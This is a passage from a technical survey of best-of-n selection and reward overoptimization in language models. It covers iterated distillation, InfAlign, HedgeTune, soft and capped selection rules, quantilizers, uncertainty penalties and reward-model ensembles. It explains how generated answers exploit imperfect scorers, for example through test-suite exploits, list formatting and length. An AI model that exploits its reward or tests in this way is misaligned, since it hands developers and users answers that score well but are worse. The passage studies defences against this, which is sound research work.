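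A model distilled from best-of-n can be the starting point for another round of best-of-n. If each distillation is perfect, two rounds are equivalent to best-of-n² from the original model, and M rounds to best-of-n^M. The KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples in a single round, but it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent single selection | KL from the original model (nats) |
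|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Best-of-32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.9 |
| 20 | Best-of-1,048,576 | 12.9 |
| 30 | Best-of-1.07 billion | 19.8 |

No one could draw a billion answers to every question, but 30 rounds of training are feasible. In the ideal case, an exploit that the original model writes once in a million attempts would make up about 65% of the trained model's answers after 20 rounds. But real training uses a limited number of samples, so it may never sample such a rare exploit, although it could still reach one by reinforcing similar answers.

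The practical version of BOND generates only three answers per prompt at each step. Two come from a copy of the model, called the anchor, and one comes from the model in training. The model learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers, and receives a penalty if its answer scores below both. The anchor then moves a little toward the model, so the target keeps improving.

In a summarization experiment, the reward from imitating a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 leveled off, while the reward from the repeated version kept rising. Google used the method for several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1. The reward curves plot the proxy score, so they don't show when true quality would have started to fall. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimization.

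Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n gives a rough idea of the risk. If true reward peaks at n = 64, a model that perfectly imitates best-of-64 gets the whole gain. Running best-of-64 on that model is equivalent to running best-of-4,096 on the original, which keeps 73% of the gain. A third round is equivalent to best-of-262,144 and keeps only 19%, though they tested the formula only up to n = 60,000.

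### Reward models trained on best-of-n data

Best-of-n can also shape the reward model. Developers often build preference data by sampling N answers and pairing the best with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the original model, the learned reward is

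r̂(y) = log(π_N(y)/π_0(y)) + a constant,

where π_N is best-of-N from the original model π_0. The reward is thus the logarithm of the density ratio. For long answers, it is very close to (N−1)·log u plus a constant.

A larger N widens the gaps between the answers' scores but keeps the answers in the same order. The learned reward implies that an answer at the 90th percentile beats a median answer 64% of the time with N = 2, and more than 99.9% of the time with N = 16. This increase comes from how the developer built the pairs, though the developer may mistake it for greater certainty about quality.

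The wider gaps matter when the reward is used for training. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning on this reward with a KL penalty of strength β produces a model that matches best-of-m, where m = 1 + (N−1)/β. If N is 16 and β is 0.1, the trained model matches best-of-151. Applying best-of-10 to that model at inference time would match best-of-1,510, although nobody sampled more than 16 answers at once.

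In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N candidates as the winner. The formula is then only approximate, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that the approximation improves as N grows, provided the learned rewards are bounded. A larger N also leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers, so they recommend it mainly when preference labels are scarce.

The guarantee that the learned reward ranks answers correctly assumes that the labels follow the true reward. If an imperfect reward model picks the winners instead, the learned reward reproduces that model's ranking, including its mistakes.

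### Training that anticipates selection

If a developer knows that a system will use best-of-n, training can prepare the model for it. Ordinary training tries to make each answer good on average, whereas best-of-n needs only one good candidate that the scorer will recognize. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, train a model to maximize its win rate after selection, minus a KL penalty. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a transformed reward. Their method has three steps:

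1. Score 100 answers from the original model to each training prompt, and use them to convert every proxy score into a quantile u.
2. Replace the quantile with a reward suited to the selection method, such as e^(10u) for best-of-4.
3. Train the model on the new reward with a KL penalty.

With a training reward of e^(10u), where u is an answer's proxy-score quantile, moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. This suits best-of-4, which usually discards mediocre answers. But it also makes training depend most on the highest proxy scores, where errors do the most damage.

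Balashankar and colleagues' method raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, compared with the best existing methods. A larger model judged the answers. Its judgments are better evidence than the proxy score, though they matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The researchers also trained models to resist attackers who sample many answers and use the worst. For these models they emphasized the lowest scores instead, and win rates rose by up to 5%.

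They report that converting scores to quantiles reduces reward hacking. To test this, they added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred answers in the training data and to the rejected answers in the test data. Reward models with scores calibrated this way were misled less often. But an exact conversion to quantiles can't change the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it can't correct a scorer that ranks an exploit first.

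The KL penalty in InfAlign applies to the model before selection, not to the answers users receive, so it doesn't limit the combined pressure that training and selection put on the score. Balashankar and colleagues chose this so that the model would remain useful for other tasks and with other sampling methods.

Chow and colleagues take a different approach that can reduce reliance on the proxy. During training, the verifier selects an answer, but the model's reward depends on whether that answer is correct. When the verifier selects a correct answer, training makes the model less likely to write answers that the verifier would have rated higher. The model can therefore learn to avoid mistakes that the verifier overrates.

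On MATH, this training raised Gemma 2B's best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%, and its single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. Training with the same verifier that would later select the answers was critical. Variants that used the correct answers for selection during training improved best-of-32 accuracy much less. A developer who later replaces the verifier may therefore lose part of the benefit.

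Those variants were better at producing at least one correct answer. One raised the share of MATH problems that Gemma solved within 32 attempts from 60.0% to 67.0%. Such training puts much more weight on problems the model rarely solves than on those it solves half the time, which get little weight because 32 attempts will almost certainly solve them. Bagirov and colleagues train on the highest reward among k attempts, which extends this idea to rewards that vary by degree. This improved results by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

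Whether such training reduces or deepens reliance on the proxy depends on what scores the selected answer. Chow and colleagues' method penalizes the verifier's mistakes because it has access to correct answers. If the same imperfect test suite both selects the answer and determines the reward, a single attempt among k that exploits the tests is enough to earn the full reward, so training encourages the model to keep producing exploits among its candidates. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so getting the benefit of Chow and colleagues' method there would require fresh human judgments or another score whose errors differ from the selector's.

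## Selection rules that cap how hard the score is pursued

When a system searches for answers with the same score used in training, a limit on training doesn't limit that search, but the selection rule can. The simplest way is to use a smaller n. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, however much the scorer overrates it. A smaller n also gives up some real improvement, so a developer has to find the n at which true reward peaks, known as the hacking threshold. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hedging" for deliberately selecting less greedily on the proxy score.

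### Finding the peak with labelled answers

Their HedgeTune algorithm has three steps:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u among the model's answers.
3. Solve for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward.

For best-of-n, the third step means solving

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1,

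where Q(u) is the average true reward at quantile u. The factor 1 + n·log u is positive above the quantile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 100 the dividing line is at the 99th percentile. Raising n moves probability from answers below the line to answers above it, and true reward peaks where this stops helping. The method assumes a single peak, which isn't guaranteed.

Step 1 takes the most resources. Best-of-100 depends so heavily on the top of the ranking that 1,000 labelled answers to a prompt give an estimate about as precise as 20 answers drawn from the best-of-100 distribution itself. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking the true rewards from a language-model judge, or from a reward model that needs too much compute to run on every answer. HedgeTune then protects against the original scorer's errors, except those that the judge or second reward model shares.

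They first tested hedging on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy score equalled the true reward except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a tuned version of soft best-of-n, which is less greedy. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, the soft version achieved about 10% more true reward from around n = 50 upward. The true reward from ordinary best-of-n peaked and then fell in this test, so a smaller n would have closed part of the gap.

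Khalaf and colleagues ran their second test on the small proxies from their repeat of the gold-model experiment. In runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or the softness of the selection reached the peak and avoided the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no selection. The gold model could label all 10 million responses, which human raters could not do. The researchers say an ordinary search over settings can also find a good one when only preference data is available.

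### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point from the scores alone, separately for each question. After each new answer, their tail-tension rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower group is more spread out, the rule puts the fitted values into the formula for n*, which is roughly the number of answers at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as well as the highest-scoring correct one. Sampling stops once the number of answers reaches that estimate, but never before 32.

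In tests with RAMO, a reward model whose scores often led best-of-n to pick wrong answers, stopping early was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n on problems where more sampling lowered accuracy, and it needed far fewer samples. As the theory predicts, stopping early did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising with more samples. A user can't tell in advance which kind of problem they have.

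The estimate of n* is also sensitive to small errors in the fitted standard deviations. Suppose the fitted means are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for the higher-scoring group and 1.6 for the lower-scoring group. The formula gives n* = 259. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, n* is 2,981, and if it is 1.7, n* is 59. With 32 scores split evenly between the groups, the standard error of that standard deviation is about 0.3, even if each answer is assigned to the correct group. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more study for scores that are far from normal or don't form two groups, and for cases where wrong answers score higher on average.

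### Choosing at random among the good candidates

Soft best-of-n draws n answers as usual, then picks one at random, with answer i chosen with probability

e^(λ·r̂(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ e^(λ·r̂(yⱼ)).

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be selected, so the result is the same as a single sample. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for a fixed λ, the KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More samples therefore bring the selected answers closer to a fixed distribution instead of increasing the optimization pressure indefinitely.

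How well soft best-of-n protects against an exploit depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose 99 candidates score 0 and one exploit scores 10. With λ = 1, soft best-of-n returns the exploit 99.6% of the time, almost as often as best-of-n. HedgeTune applies the rule to the scores' quantiles instead of the raw scores, which removes the exploit's large lead. With λ = 10 and 100 candidates, it returns the top-ranked answer only about 10% of the time. With many candidates, this version makes no answer more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely as it is under the original model, a limit close to λ once λ is above about 5.

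Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, randomizes the number of samples. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many answers. The density ratio at quantile u is

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)),

which reaches at most μ + 1, the average number of samples. The rule has one setting, which can take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number. When scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Ordinary best-of-n is already within 0.024 nats by the same measure, so the improvement is small. It also concerns the proxy score. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and fell much as it did under best-of-n, so the rule helps against hacking only if μ is well chosen.

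The most direct test of soft selection under known scorer errors comes from *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. At each decision the model proposed 75 short action sequences, and a simulator predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers gave this simulator one of three faults, then compared best-of-75 with four settings of soft selection on 60 tasks. The table shows the setting they highlight for each fault.

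| Fault in the simulator | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (λ = 16) | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (λ = 8) | 7.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (λ = 2) | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%. Soft selection did better than best-of-75 under each fault, but the best λ differed between faults, and a very small λ lost most of the gain. The evidence is modest because each figure comes from 600 episodes and the table shows settings picked after seeing the results. If the episodes are independent, a difference of 4 points is about 1.5 standard errors.

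Best-of-75 with a faultless simulator completed only 49.8% of episodes safely, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators, though best-of-75 had fewer violations. The score covers only five control steps, so it is a proxy even when the simulator is exact. Soft selection may also have reduced the effect of that weakness.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a strict filter, which discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring of the rest. With random position errors, it chose an action that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The filter can't remove unsafe actions that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, so the search can still select them.

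### Penalizing large density ratios

With best-of-n, one number sets both the amount of computation and the pressure on the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in InferenceTimePessimism. The name refers to a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed data: be pessimistic about options that the data says little about. The rule aims for the policy that maximizes

average r̂ − (β/2) · χ²,

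where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy and a larger β means more caution. This divergence penalizes very large density ratios much more heavily than KL does. The solution gives each answer the density ratio

w(y) = max(0, r̂(y) − t) / β,

with the threshold t chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below t are never returned, and above t the ratio rises in a straight line with the score. If scores run from 0 to 1, no answer becomes more than 1 + 1/β times likelier.

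The algorithm approximates this policy from samples:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the t for which the average of w over these answers is 1.
3. Go through N further answers in turn, accepting each with probability w(y) divided by the largest value w could take, and return the first one accepted.
4. If the rule accepts none, return one more random draw.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first set of answers in step 3 to save computation.

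A KL penalty would be much harder to apply this way. Step 3 needs about as many samples as the largest density ratio, and the KL penalty's ideal policy can have ratios as large as e^(1/β). At β = 0.05, that means up to 485 million samples for the KL penalty and 21 for the chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is somewhat larger than 1/β, regret is at most a constant times

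ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β,

where ε is the reward model's error and C is the coverage coefficient. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third is the cost of too little. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε·√C, the level that no algorithm can avoid. In the earlier example with C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from order 0.13 for a tuned best-of-n to order 0.04. The price is more sampling, on the order of 450 answers times a logarithm instead of about 160. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about 1/ε samples to do this well.

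For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes. Huang and colleagues note that it is a lower bound, so true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

The next table shows their results with Phi-3-Mini generating the answers. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy from a single sample, with the figure for best-of-8,192 in brackets.

| Test | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
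|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9% (−5.6%) | +5.6% (+4.1%) | +12.0% (+12.1%) | +12.4% (+13.1%) |
| MMLU | −0.7% (−5.6%) | +14.3% (+7.6%) | +24.5% (+25.4%) | +21.1% (+16.2%) |
| MATH | +3.4% (+3.3%) | +18.4% (+15.4%) | +41.5% (+41.7%) | +26.7% (+21.7%) |

The rule clearly prevented the loss that OASST, the worst of the four reward models, caused on GSM8K. Elsewhere, many differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found but left n at 8,192. The later paper by Sriraman and Adam Block, who also co-wrote this one, concludes that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

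### Drawing from the top 1/M of scores

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to separate computation from pressure:

1. Draw N answers and rank them by proxy score, breaking ties at random.
2. Return one of the top N/M answers (rounded up), each with equal probability.

With M = 100 and N = 1,000, the rule picks at random from the ten highest-scoring answers. If N is no larger than M, only one answer qualifies, so the rule is ordinary best-of-n. As N grows, the result approaches the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of its answers by score.

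The rule returns each sampled answer with probability at most M/N, and N samples contain a given response y N·π_ref(y) times on average. No response can therefore be more than M times as likely as under π_ref, however large N is. If 0.1% of a model's answers exploit the scorer, this rule with M = 100 returns an exploit at most 10% of the time, whereas best-of-n almost always returns one when n is large enough.

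Sriraman and Block derive the rule from a penalty on density ratios above M. The penalty is so steep that no gain in score could justify crossing the limit. The best policy therefore raises the highest-scoring answers to exactly M times their original probability and drops the rest. Up to a constant, its win-rate regret is at most

M·ε_pair + coverage term + 1/N,

where ε_pair is the share of pairs that the scorer misorders. More samples shrink the last term and leave the others alone. Sriraman and Block also construct problems where InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, has a win-rate regret larger than theirs by any chosen factor.

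The ideal version at M = 100 works like resampling until an answer reaches the top 1%. It has the same proxy win rate as best-of-199 but a slightly higher KL divergence. A developer worried about a rare exploit should still prefer it, because it makes any answer at most 100 times more likely, while best-of-199 can make one up to 199 times more likely.

However, the extra samples add little. Going from best-of-100 to unlimited samples with M = 100 raises the proxy win rate from 99.0% to 99.5%. If scores are normally distributed, the average score rises from 2.51 to 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The rule makes a large N safe to use, but N = M already gives most of the benefit. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where developers don't need a guarantee that holds as N grows. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test this expectation experimentally.

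The table compares the four kinds of rule by average true reward on Huang and colleagues' problem with three possible answers. The best answer is drawn 5% of the time, an overrated answer that is only half as good 0.5% of the time, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. Every row except the first assumes unlimited samples, and soft best-of-n uses the raw scores.

| Rule | Cautious setting | Moderate setting | Greedy setting |
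|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.19 (n = 4) | 0.84 (n = 60) | 0.50 (n = 1,000) |
| Soft best-of-n | 0.23 (λ = 2) | 0.85 (λ = 8) | 0.54 (λ = 30) |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 0.26 (β = 0.2) | 0.92 (β = 0.011) | 0.50 (β = 0.0005) |
| Top 1/M | 0.21 (M = 4) | 0.95 (M = 20) | 0.50 (M = 200) |

The setting matters far more here than the rule. With a good setting, the last two rules do best because they can use many samples to avoid worthless answers without concentrating on the overrated one.

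### The link to quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the top-1/M policy a decade before it was used with language models. She designed it for hypothetical AI agents that might pursue a badly specified goal too hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. Her agent, called a quantilizer, takes a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution is π_ref, the utility is r̂ and q is 1/M, this is exactly the policy that Sriraman and Block derive. They don't mention quantilizers or cite Taylor's paper.

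Taylor's argument for the rule covers harms that the utility function leaves out. Let c(y) be the unmeasured harm of answer y, which may be zero but not negative. Since the density ratio w is at most M,

average harm of selected answers = average of w·c over π_ref ≤ M × average harm under π_ref.

Picking at random from the top 10% of answers causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which answers cause it. The rule also gives the highest average score of any rule with the same guarantee. To keep expected harm within M times the base level, whatever the harm is, a rule can't make any answer more than M times likelier than it is under the base distribution, because the harm might occur only in that answer. Under that cap, the average score is highest when the top-scoring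 answers get as much probability as possible, which is how this rule assigns it.

The proof uses only the cap, so the same guarantee holds for best-of-n with M = n. Sriraman and Block's proof contains the same step, applied to the scorer's ranking errors instead of harm.

### What the caps cost and what they assume

A cap limits the selection of rare excellent answers as well as rare exploits, so with a sound proof checker it would only do harm. Suppose the scorer is perfect and only 0.1% of a model's answers to a hard problem are correct. Best-of-10,000 returns a correct answer more than 99.99% of the time. Picking at random from the top 1% returns one about 10% of the time, however many answers the model writes, and InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 does no better.

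*Best-of-Tails* tries to avoid this by adjusting its caution to each prompt. Its weights have the form

max(0, 1 + (α−1)·r̂/λ)^(1/(α−1)),

where a larger λ here means softer selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 it is linear in the score, like InferenceTimePessimism. The method estimates the upper tail of the scores and moves toward the linear rule when it judges the tail to be heavy. The paper reports better results than fixed rules across several combinations of models and reward models. But the tail of the scores doesn't reveal whether the top answers are good, and a rule that relaxes its caution in response to the scores loses part of the protection that a fixed cap gives.

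The harm bound is also only as good as the reference policy. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition behind the bound, which is that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures but should remember to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible when the reference policy imitates careful people, but much less so when it has already been trained against the same scorer. If such a policy exploits the scorer in 5% of its answers, picking from the top-scoring 5% can return an exploit every time without violating the bound.

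MIRI lists repeated decisions as another weakness. If an agent picks from the top eighth of its options twice in a row, a particular pair of choices can become 64 times as likely, rather than 8. A harm that depends on a whole sequence of actions can therefore become more likely than the cap on a single action would allow, as can exploits in step-by-step search. To keep the original guarantee, the developer would have to rank and select whole sequences.

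Finally, someone has to choose M. Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and true reward equals the score minus an unmeasured harm. The table shows the lowest average true reward that the harm bound allows, for three levels of average harm under the reference policy.

| M | Average harm 0.01 | Average harm 0.1 | Average harm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | −0.01 | −0.10 | −1.00 |
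| 2 | 0.78 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.75 | −8.25 |
| 100 | 1.67 | −7.33 | −97.33 |
| 1,000 | −6.63 | −96.63 | −996.63 |

Strong selection is worthwhile even in the worst case if the reference policy does little harm, but if the policy does a lot, all but very mild selection makes the worst case worse. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes that a quantilizer is the best choice if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitating the base distribution is better otherwise. The right column depends on a harm that the score, by assumption, doesn't measure, so a developer can estimate that harm only by examining what the reference policy does without selection.

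## Correcting the score for its own uncertainty

A cap on selection, such as InferenceTimePessimism or the top-1/M rule, limits how likely any answer can become, whether or not its score is reliable. A developer can instead lower each answer's score according to how unreliable that score probably is, and then pick the answer with the highest corrected score:

r̂(y) − λ · uncertainty(y).

λ sets how strong the correction is. Unlike a smaller n, the correction changes how the answers are ranked. The uncertainty is hard to estimate without knowing the true reward.

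### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues call their method "caution". It reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which pays an agent a bonus for reaching situations where a small network makes poor predictions, since these are probably new. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

1. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, which nobody has to label.
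2. A small network learns to predict the features that the reward model computes from these answers in one of its internal layers.
3. For each new answer, the system measures the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, and subtracts λ times that difference from the score.

The penalty takes roughly as much compute as the score itself. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on all three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with 512 samples.

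| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline in GSM8K accuracy but did not eliminate it. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its table shows a peak of 82.6% followed by a drop to 81.1% at n = 512. The reported 15.5% relative gain compares that peak with plain best-of-n at n = 512. With 512 samples for both, the gain is 13.4%.

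The choice of features affects accuracy. When the small network predicted the output of a random network, as in random network distillation, a later variant of curiosity, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error but did slightly worse, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well, which weakens the penalty.

### Why the penalty did better alone

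On BigBench-Hard, using the penalty alone gave the right answer twice as often as combining it with the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model mostly responds to superficial signs of quality on problems much harder than its training data. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward model's score to the penalty improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The penalty may mainly detect missing answer lines. A network trained on grade-school mathematics is unlikely to recognize correct reasoning on BigBench-Hard's varied reasoning tasks, but it could recognize a familiar layout. In the laundry problem, caution moved the wrong, badly formatted answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000. In another, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to 1st. A simple program that discarded answers without the required final line might achieve much of the same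 gain. The result is good evidence that this reward model undervalues following the format, but weaker evidence that caution detects bad reasoning.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting. They assume that all of the score's errors come from an answer's atypical features and that these features never affect the answer's true quality.

A small example shows how much depends on the last assumption. Suppose each answer has a typical feature a and an atypical feature b, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The score is a + b, and the penalty is the absolute value of b. The table shows the average true reward of the selected answer.

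| Contribution of b | Best-of-100 | Best-of-100 with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inflates the score, so true reward is a | 1.77 | 2.33 |
| Adds real quality, so true reward is a + b | 3.55 | 3.02 |

The scores and penalties are identical in both rows, so a developer can't tell from them whether the penalty helps.

### Ensembles of reward models

An older approach trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k scores:

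- **Mean:** the average of the k scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the k scores.
- **Variance-penalized:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores.

Suppose five reward models all give one answer a score of 2, while another answer gets one score of 8 and four scores of 1. The second answer has a higher mean (2.4 versus 2), but a lower minimum (1 versus 2) and a lower variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 (−1.5 versus 2).

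Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. At 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved a gold score about 30% higher than the average for single models. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the gain was about 75%. The gold score did not decline at any n when answers were selected by the ensemble's minimum score or with the variance penalty. It did decline when they were selected by the mean score and the labels were noisy, because one member's large error can still raise the mean.

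Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

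Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above an unselected one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members didn't. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

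Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which preference data doesn't provide. If one member scores every answer 5 points lower than the others, its score will usually be the minimum, and the other members will hardly matter. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that keeps scores near zero.

Another obstacle is the memory and training time that a full ensemble requires. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached several scoring heads to one shared network and found that it performed similarly to a full ensemble while using much less of both. But if the shared network misrepresents an answer, every head receives the same faulty information.

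### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that raised the score from every reward model in an ensemble. When they trained a chatbot against an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training on factual accuracy made them shorter and removed many of the numbers. These results come from reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. The researchers suggest that the reward models all err in the same direction on answers unlike their training data, so their scores agree where uncertainty should be high.

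*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why disagreement between judges can't reveal errors they all share. Suppose every judge gives an answer 3 extra points for using bullet points. Their scores are then the same as accurate judges would give an answer that really was 3 points better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

They also give the standard formula for how much averaging helps. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

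σ² · (1 + (J−1)·ρ) / J.

In one test, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

In another test, a 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and five judges scored them. On 120 test problems, selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Selecting by the minimum score or the variance-penalized score gave 10.8% in both cases, and a perfect scorer would have reached 36.7%. No way of combining the scores was reliably better than the mean. Using all five judges raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

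Other uncertainty estimates have had mixed results. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to estimate uncertainty in reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares ensembles with several alternatives. These methods generally identified reliable scores better than a naive baseline, but their performance varied across datasets and metrics.

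### Favoring answers close to the rest

A developer can also favor typical answers without estimating the scorer's uncertainty. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for resembling the other samples:

r̂(yᵢ) + β · (1/n) · Σⱼ similarity(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Another network turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The rule is the same as best-of-n when β = 0, and when β is very large it returns the answer most similar to the others, which works somewhat like a majority vote for free-form text.

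The researchers chose similarity because an answer's probability is a poor measure of how typical its meaning is. Two sentences that differ only in a contraction count as completely different outputs, and a long answer has a tiny probability whatever its meaning. They note that comparing all pairs takes time proportional to n². Cosine similarity doesn't require this, because comparing each answer once with the average of the normalized lists gives the same result.

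They tuned β on prompts scored by a gold model, and about ten prompts were enough to find a good value. The rule beat best-of-n in most of their settings, where the proxy scores were only weakly correlated with the gold scores. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested more reward models. The table shows how often each method beat best-of-128 according to a gold reward model, counting a tie as half a win.

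| Proxy and dataset | Correlation with gold scores | Random answer | Most central answer | Score plus similarity | Score plus length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| OASST, helpfulness | 0.39 | 23.6% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 0.8% | 6.1% | 49.9% | 50.2% |

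The similarity bonus helped most with a proxy so poor that a random answer beat its best-of-128 choice more than half the time. With the best proxy, the bonus made no difference. Across all 15 combinations of proxy and dataset, the bonus's win rate ranged from 49.0% to 62.2%.

The last column comes from a much simpler rule, which penalizes short answers by subtracting β divided by the answer's length in tokens. It did about as well in many settings. Since the gold standard is also a reward model, some of the gain may reflect that model's preference for longer answers.

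Ichihara and colleagues interpret the similarity bonus as protection against the worst case. They prove that a version of the rule that samples answers from an optimized distribution is optimal when an adversary can change the scores but must make similar changes to similar answers. They did not check whether real reward models' errors fit this condition. They also warn that planning for the worst case is too conservative when the proxy is good.

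### Temper and tilt

The tilted policy multiplies an answer's original probability by an exponential function of its score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also raise the original probability to a power:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · e^(β·r̂(y)).

When α is above 1, the rule favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability. When β is negative, a high score counts against an answer. The researchers choose both values to maximize true reward on 200 examples with known answers.

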